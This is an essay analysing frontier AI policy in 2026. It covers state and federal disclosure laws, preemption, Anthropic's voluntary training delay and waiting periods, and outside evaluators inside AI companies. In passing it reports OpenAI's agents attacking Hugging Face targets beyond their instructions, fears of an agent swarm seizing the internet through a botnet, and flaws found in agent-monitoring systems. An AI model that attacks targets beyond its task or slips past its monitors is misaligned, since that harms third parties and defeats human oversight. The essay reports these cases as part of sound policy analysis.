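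A startup that modifies someone else's model may face a greater risk, because California counts the computing power used for the original training as well as for any later changes. On one reading, a small company that adjusts a very large open model could become a frontier developer and have to publish its own reports. Legislators could fix this by counting only the computing power that the company added.

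Such rules may also favour large companies. The biggest developers already write safety frameworks, so a law requiring them adds little to their costs, while a new competitor has to write one from scratch once it grows large enough to be covered. This advantage seems small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Large companies would gain far more from a modest national law that stopped states from passing stricter ones.

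The trade association that Schruers leads estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. The association counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, very few of which deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

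Fortune (2026) published an argument that the feared patchwork of frontier safety laws "bears little resemblance to reality" because the leading states are in effect setting a national standard. The similarity of the three laws supports this. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours would meet New York's deadline and, unless someone is in imminent danger, California's too. The argument would weaken if states adopted requirements that no single policy could satisfy.

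### A national law that cancels state laws

A disclosure law is hardest to judge when passing it would cancel or prevent a stronger law. It might benefit the country as a whole but leave people in the strictest states worse off. Because a frontier developer usually offers the same model everywhere, people well beyond those states could be worse off too.

The main American example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is stronger than most disclosure laws. The table compares SB 53 with the version of the act that its sponsors introduced in July.

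| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if someone is killed or injured | Reportable in every case |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
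| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No provision |

The outside auditor checks each year whether a company followed its own framework, which is the compliance standard. The licensed outside verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. Companies need a verifier once they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier must report at least every six months, and if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

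The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days while gathering evidence and, after a formal finding, for renewable 90-day periods. Anyone who wilfully ignored an order could go to prison for up to ten years. If Congress passed this, the United States would go well beyond disclosure.

The bill also sets a standard for acceptable safeguards, which the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not. A company's safeguards are acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, allowing for the size and probability of both. This standard can permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model would save 100,000 lives through medical research but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 5 million people. The expected loss is 50,000 lives, so the model passes, although many people would refuse to accept a 1% chance of such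 a disaster whatever the benefits.

In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas.

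The June draft would have barred state laws for three years, but the July clause never expires. It also has no start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, while companies would have at least another year before they had to publish federal frameworks or undergo audits. If the clause cancels existing state laws, nobody would be legally required to have a framework during that time. But because of the word "new", a court could decide that the clause preserves obligations states had already imposed.

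Under the bill, federal officials could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies as training becomes cheaper. It would also make it hard to respond if someone found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power, which is the problem Newsom raised in 2024. Only Congress, not the states, could fill this gap, because the clause covers developers of AI models of any size. The ozone treaty, by contrast, allowed its parties to tighten limits without negotiating a new agreement. The bill would give officials that freedom over the contents of safety frameworks, which they would have to review every year.

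### Floor or ceiling?

The sponsors' case for a single rule rests partly on saving companies money and partly on sharing enforcement with the states. In a question-and-answer document on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called the arrangement "cooperative federalism". State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' confidential reports and could sue violators themselves, so enforcement would not depend entirely on a federal government that might be weak. The July bill keeps this idea but bars states from suing over a violation that the federal attorney general is already pursuing in court.

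Sharing enforcement guards against a federal government that ignores violations, but not against a standard that turns out to be too low. In *Congress Should Do Something*, legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) weighed these effects for the June draft. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so broad. The draft would have preempted most state laws on how companies build AI models, including a California law that makes them summarise their training data. The July clause covers fewer subjects but lasts indefinitely, so his verdict may not apply to it.

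An invented example shows when a ceiling is worth accepting. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 4% under existing state laws and would be 3% under the federal bill. If states remain free to act, there is a 30% chance that one of them passes a stronger law, which would cut the risk to 2% everywhere.

| Outcome in Congress | Average risk |
|---|---|
| No federal law | 3.4% |
| Federal law as a ceiling | 3.0% |
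| Federal law as a floor | 2.7% |

Here even the ceiling is better than no federal law, but it would be worse if the chance of a stronger state law were above 50%. The length of the ban therefore matters a great deal. A 30% chance over three years could easily become more than 50% over ten, so a three-year ceiling might be better than no federal law and a permanent one worse.

The floor would result in the lowest risk if it passed. It would reduce the average risk by 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 for the ceiling, so campaigners should hold out for the floor if its chance of passing is at least four sevenths of the ceiling's. For example, if the ceiling had a 50% chance, the floor would need about 29%.

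Recent experience doesn't clearly show how likely states are to go further. Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed SB 53. But Colorado replaced a broader AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a sitting state senator. The federal government can evidently discourage state laws without a preemption statute.

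*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. If the state shows that officials can make good use of incident reports, other legislatures will have an example to copy. A ceiling would end that experiment before California had published its first annual totals.

A floor would create another problem, because someone has to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injured someone. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its coverage would be narrower. A court could compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule, and might reach a different result each way. At the panel Keith reported on, Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, said Congress should instead find the strongest state protections and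 match them in a national law. Ordinary legal rules could then resolve any direct conflicts.

The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since its introduction on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte still hoped in September for a November hearing. On 19 November Trahan instead released an outline that turns the ceiling into a floor. Lau and colleagues say the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan has not yet released the full text. The present Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

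The November elections improved the floor's prospects in Congress. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. But any bill will also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Supporters of the floor may therefore have to choose between accepting a ceiling that expires and leaving the matter to the states until at least 2029.

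## How much is a short voluntary slowdown worth?

While Congress debates floors and ceilings for AI rules, some AI companies have voluntarily slowed parts of their own work. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 is the best documented case, and forecasters have estimated how much time it gains.

### From the employees' letter to the training delay

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter to the US government. They asked it to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems help to develop better ones. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could therefore sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both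 endorsed the letter.

The number of signatures later passed 1,300, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Fist and Khan recommended "low-regret" preparations, meaning steps that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be overblown. These steps reduce no risk by themselves, so almost all their value lies in what they make possible later.

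On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

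He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress and then seek an agreement with China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but President Trump did not. Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

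On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large dataset. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will not use that model to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety work.

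Amodei presented these steps as a demonstration of five principles for a federal law:

- Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
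- Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance capabilities further.

OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later, calling for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and for proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each new capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Altman called the limits a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, so there is little yet to evaluate. OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models was more concrete, and the company said the pause had a "real competitive cost".

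### How fast was Anthropic moving?

Judging a slowdown by the improvement standard requires a baseline, and METR supplied one in November after examining Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it.

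Outsiders could not have detected this acceleration themselves. As thezvi explains, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic also redacted some of the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk giving competitors "a road map for others to go faster", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

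Six weeks looks short against METR's figure. If Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks and then continued at 1.9 times its old pace, it would have made up the lost progress less than seven weeks after restarting. To bring its average pace over a year down to the old one, it would have to stop for nearly six months of that year. Across METR's interval, the required stop ranges from four months to almost eight.

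### Why six weeks shrink to three days

Anthropic did not stop all progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long the slowdown postpones dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

He says this is because Anthropic delayed one training run while its research and development continued. Its staff can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and use existing models to help them. Losing two or three days out of 42 means the company keeps about 94% of the progress it would otherwise have made in that time. Amodei partly agrees. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wrote in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research would make up for some of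 the delay, but by no means all of it.

METR's findings make the low estimate more plausible. If Anthropic sped up mainly because AI was helping its researchers, postponing a training run leaves that help in place.

The 14-day rule acts on that cause directly, and its estimated effect in the same forecasting model is larger, though it is only a third as long. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

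| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait, because the wait applies again to each new model. But each wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose six generations of models lie between now and superintelligence, and each makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take 9.3 days with the new one, so they lose 4.7 days. Over six generations, they lose 28 days. With a 60-day wait,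 they lose 20 days per generation, or 120 days in total.

These estimates are generous in some ways. They assume that developers keep the waiting period throughout the automation of AI research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Both analyses rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement does not confirm that the model is right.

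Slowing Anthropic by three days does not postpone the first dangerous system if another company would have built that system anyway. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes a Google manager as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

Counting days of delay also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others. It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic could have done all this without delaying anything, but then the new model might have existed before the protections did.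 Nobody can steal a model's weights before it is trained, so the delay may be worth its full six weeks against theft, even if it is worth only three days against the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

The delay narrowly passes the improvement standard on these grounds. The 14-day rule would probably do more if Anthropic kept it, and the company would visibly sacrifice less.

### Measured against an extra year or two

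Amodei's September essay gives a rough standard for how much time would be enough. He wrote that companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, and if the companies used that time for alignment research. Six weeks is about 12% of a year, and three days is less than 1%.

A single training delay fails the full-solution standard, but nobody at Anthropic has said that one would be enough. The standard is more informative when applied to the law Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, and they conclude that his pacing proposals in their current form would not gain the year or two he asked for. His plan also includes safety thresholds and the power to block models, which might add more time, but he has not shown how the parts add up to a year.

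An agency could lengthen the wait, as Amodei proposes and Lifland recommends, but a longer wait brings its own problems. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader discussed a version in which companies may use a model for AI research only if it was trained at least nine months earlier. The reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence about whether the models were aligned, and that regulators would struggle to decide when a model's training had ended. Companies keep adjusting models for months, so people could disagree about that date.

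Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. He also disputes Amodei's estimate of how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence. On that view, Amodei's programme would be a partial measure even if it fully succeeded.

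The usefulness of extra time has also changed. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate later that year among people who all considered AI dangerous. The organisers could not find anyone to defend such a short pause, and many participants thought it would only delay the same events or lead to a sudden jump when it ended. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a month of safety research is worth far more in 2026 than in 2023, though a month may still be too short.

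### Can anyone outside check the delay?

It is hard to establish whether Anthropic has done what it announced. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to restart.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives some independent reason to believe that it changed its plans. In the filing, made on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company stated that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. Lying to investors in such a document risks serious legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The filing is weaker evidence of how long the real delay was. In the 2023 debate, most participants expected companies to need more than six months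 to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case a six-month pause would have changed nothing. Similarly, Anthropic's real delay is shorter than six weeks if it would not have been ready to train until mid-December, which only its own staff could know.

The 14-day rule has a different weakness in its exemption for safety work. Suppose on the fifth day a researcher uses the new model to find out why a training method produces deceptive answers. Fixing the method makes the next model more honest and also better at programming. Anthropic could reasonably class this as safety research, but a strict auditor might call it a breach. Evaluators inside the company could examine such cases, while the public could not.

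A law would have to overcome the same difficulty for every company it covered. In September Amodei had pointed to SALT, the Cold War talks that limited nuclear missiles, as a model for limiting recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether an AI is training its successor or answering questions about recipes. This is a strong objection to verifying a treaty from a distance, but a weaker one to a domestic law, since American authorities could require access to a company's records.

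### Does a voluntary delay bring a law closer?

The delay is worth about two and a half days by the most direct measure, but its effect on legislation could easily matter more. If a legal 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days, then raising the chance of such a law by two percentage points is worth another two and a half days. Lowering the chance by more than two points would outweigh the direct benefit. The comparison is rough because the figures refer to slightly different milestones, but nobody can estimate Congress's chance of passing such a law to within two points.

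Amodei expects good practice to spread through what he calls a race to the top. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in that policy. Events in autumn 2026 partly support this. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But OpenAI had paused training in September, before Anthropic delayed its own. Rivals also kept releasing products, as did Anthropic, which launched new models ten days after the September essay and again in November.

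Voluntary caution can also give a company a reason to want a law. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are essential to keep more careful companies from falling behind. A company that has already accepted a 14-day wait gives up less under a law that requires one, and gains more because the law also binds everyone else. Lifland adds that practising the technique is useful in itself. If the experiment shows where the line between safety and capabilities work is hard to draw, legislators can write a better rule.

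The evidence on crowding out suggests that a short voluntary slowdown is unlikely to weaken demand for tough regulation. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes weaken that demand most when the whole industry takes part, which is not the case here. Amodei has also been explicit about the limits of what companies can do alone, writing that putting the rules into law was "the only way to ensure widespread compliance". In the carbon tax experiments, this kind of frankness prevented crowding out.

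The main obstacles to a law predate the delay. Trump rejected the September proposals, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that a pacing rule would take four to six years from first draft to enforcement, because an agency would have to hire staff, consult the public and survive lawsuits. Another commenter answered that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the 11 September 2001 attacks and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. If the four-to-six-year estimate is right, voluntary waiting periods would have to last through the years when they matter most.

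Anthropic's lobbying will be a better guide to its effect on the law than another delay would be. The draft bill it circulated in October reflected its proposals from June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and only after persuading a federal judge. The November principles are considerably stronger. They include the waiting period, and according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they oppose both broad preemption and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. The delay will look more like a first step if Anthropic now asks legislators for a bill with those features, but the essay will have changed little if Anthropic keeps promoting the October text.

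### Critics who want a full stop

Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna had reacted similarly in September. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that he wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law.

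Lifland calls the November essay a step in the right direction but would pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks this would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and that the two countries could then negotiate an agreement such as Plan A. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

Amodei gives three reasons against a pause. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Such a pause would remove the first reason. If Amodei still objected, the dispute would be about whether present methods can make AI safe, which a debate about Chinese competition could not resolve.

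### Critics who see self-interest or a gift to China

Other critics distrust the person proposing the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets those incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop a model. The New Indian Express cites economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, which is one answer to Trump's question about why any industry would ask for regulation.

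Anthropic's interests are a good reason to examine its proposals closely, but they do not show that the proposals are bad. Tests and audits cost a small company proportionately more, so the theory fits those rules fairly well. It fits the waiting period less well, because waiting hurts a company most when its newest model greatly helps its researchers, as is true of the leading companies. Le Pogam's point about officials is partly fair. Amodei asks for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but Lifland doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring risk is so poor.

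ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, gives a numerical answer to the complaint about China. It puts Chinese companies about six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely. It compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader, because they train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes benefit from theft.

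A slower leader therefore gives the follower less help. Suppose learning from American models is worth six months of progress to China, and American companies hold back their new models for an extra six months. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the American lead may hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might even widen it. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, since China is short of chips and each further advance takes several times more computing power.

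Anthropic's delay is tiny compared with the American lead over China. Even if it had set the whole American industry back six weeks while China kept its speed, it would have used up less than a quarter of that lead. A three-day setback would use up less than 2%. A critic can hardly argue both that the delay barely slows Anthropic and that it lets China win the race.

Beijing has not welcomed pacing. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the September proposals an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and protect American dominance. The charge had some basis, since Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports alongside international coordination. The *New Indian Express* analyzes this combination using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses while the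 follower sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes the follower stop sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not. The *New Indian Express* therefore argues that sharing evidence about dangerous incidents deserves more attention than Amodei gave it.

ChinaTalk's figures support an American slowdown of some months without an agreement, but give much less support to the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. If Chinese companies kept their present speed, a one-year slowdown would exceed the current American lead, and a two-year slowdown would exceed even the lead America would have if China could not follow its work at all.

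## How can a partial measure be evaluated fairly in practice?

People who argued about Anthropic's training delay were often answering different questions. An evaluator can keep such questions apart by taking them in a fixed order, in writing, before giving a verdict:

1. Which risk should the measure reduce, and how far?
2. What would happen without it, and what else could its supporters realistically do?
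3. By what steps should it reduce the risk?
4. What would count as failure, and by what date?
5. Can anyone tighten it, withdraw it or quietly drop it?
6. What do its sponsors claim for it, and are they right?

The question about the target applies the full-solution standard, and the question about what would happen otherwise applies the improvement and best-alternative standards. The question about tightening applies the trajectory standard, and the questions about failure and sponsors' claims apply the compliance standard.

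An evaluation has to name a specific risk because a measure can work against one danger and fail against another. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI systems while people use them. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already run, but none would be adequate against a powerful state that operated the models itself.

The failure test has to be set before the results are known, because afterwards supporters can call almost any modest outcome a first step and critics can call it too little.

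A company can exaggerate the value of a useful measure, so sponsors' claims should be judged separately from the measure itself. Exaggeration is a reason to trust the company less, and it may weaken demand for stronger measures, but it doesn't cancel the measure's direct benefits.

### Treating a commitment as an early product

Failure is hard to define for a policy that its writers expect to revise. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared companies' early safety commitments to minimum viable products, the rough first versions that software firms release to find and fix problems.

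Karnofsky argued that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop. Nuclear engineers and drug companies have established ways to measure risk, but nobody can yet study an AI system that clearly helps people build biological weapons. Some people would halt AI development until the methods are ready, and others would delay regulation until then. Karnofsky found both options unappealing because the wait might be so long. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour in early commitments and more on how often companies revise them, and whether companies list the key open questions and eventually resolve them.

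This is a fair way to judge gaps in a first draft, but the comparison with software is weaker for safeguards against a catastrophe. A software firm can release an app early with little harm because it can repair the app after a crash. The first serious failure of such a safeguard might leave nobody able to fix anything.

Karnofsky's first criterion also rewards the wrong kind of change, since a company that loosened its policy four times in a year would satisfy it. The criterion about open questions is harder to satisfy by loosening a policy, provided someone keeps the old list of questions. The old list would show when a company had removed a question without answering it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the main version history did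 not mention this change explicitly, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

Suppose a policy requires a company to stop if its model scores above 50 on a test of dangerous chemistry. If the company discovers that the test also penalises harmless knowledge and replaces it with one that still detects dangerous models, it has corrected the policy. If the company instead raises the limit to 70 after its new model scores 60, it has weakened the policy, unless it can show that a score of 60 is harmless.

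The most useful check is to compare what the old and new versions would require in the same situation, especially the one where obeying would hurt the company most. By this test, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in 2026 by making it depend on rivals, even though the same revision added regular risk reports. A change also deserves more trust if it is made long before the rule would apply and is justified by new evidence about the danger than if it is made just before an expensive deadline.

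### Review dates, expiry and automatic tightening

Legislators can decide in advance when they will reconsider a law. A review date obliges officials to review it, but the law stays as it is if they do nothing. An expiry clause ends the law unless legislators renew it. Automatic tightening makes the requirements stricter on a schedule unless legislators intervene, as in the European Union's carbon market, where the emissions cap falls every year without a new vote. Legislatures often fail to act, so the choice between these clauses can matter as much as the original requirements.

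American drug regulation shows how an expiry clause can help. Since 1992 Congress has let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewing their products, but only for five years at a time. The agency depends on the money, so Congress has to revisit the law regularly. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because of heart risks, legislators used the renewal to give the agency new powers, including the power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale. The deadline also gives the industry some leverage, since companies negotiate with the agency before each renewal over how quickly it should review drugs.

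Drug companies wanted the renewal because it paid for faster reviews. When a law has an expiration date, its opponents can end it just by blocking a vote on renewal. The federal assault weapons ban, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004.

An expiry date can force a vote that might either strengthen a law or end it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 4% without a law, 3% with it and 1% with a stronger version. If the law is permanent and has a 10% chance of being strengthened, the average risk is 2.8%. If an expiry date raises that chance to 30%, it lowers the average risk only if the chance of the law lapsing is below 40%.

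One bill can use different clauses for different parts. A federal AI law, for instance, could tighten developers' duties automatically and let its bar on state laws expire after three years. If Congress then did nothing, the country would have more protection.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The evaluators now working inside AI companies are a good test of the procedure because their supporters and critics mostly agree on the facts. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outsiders the kind of access employees have, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

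On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that staff may talk to the METR group as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

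These arrangements mainly address the risk that a company misjudges or hides how dangerous its internal models are. A sensible target is for outsiders to learn of a serious problem early enough for someone to act. Evaluators cannot align a model or stop someone from stealing it, so whether they prevent catastrophe on their own is a poor test of their value.

Outsiders already had some access before the new arrangement, so the baseline for judging it is higher than zero. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models with METR in early 2026, though METR needed their approval before disclosing non-public information. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support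 its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Outsiders could therefore publish unfavourable findings before October, so the new arrangement cannot be credited with everything METR finds. It adds broader and more continuous access.

The realistic alternatives include more short investigations, which need fewer people, and a law that gives evaluators a right of entry. Companies could begin the short investigations at once, but the law may take years.

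### How evaluators could make AI safer

The arrangement can reduce risk only if evaluators see the right evidence, recognise a problem, and tell someone who can fix it. A pilot at OpenAI that summer suggests this can happen without much publicity. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found several flaws in the company's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, though the researchers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

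It is less certain whether a small team can see enough. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Outside researchers had this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

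Suppose evaluators read a random tenth of a company's incident records. If a problem appears in twenty records, they have an 88% chance of seeing it. If it appears in five, the chance is 41%, and if it appears in one, 10%. A small team that can read only a sample is therefore much better at finding recurring problems than a single dangerous event. These figures assume that the evaluators choose which records to read. If the company chooses, the evaluators could miss even a common problem.

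### Who controls access and publication?

Anthropic's arrangement is more open than OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, and both differ greatly from bank supervision, to which Anthropic compared its own scheme.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Resident teams at the largest banks |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Power to question bank officers under oath |
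| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material it withholds because of technical, security or intellectual property problems | Very little |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact narrow, preset categories | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information | Examination reports stay confidential |
| Legal duty to keep admitting them | None | None | Yes |
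| Power to order changes | None | None | The regulator has it |

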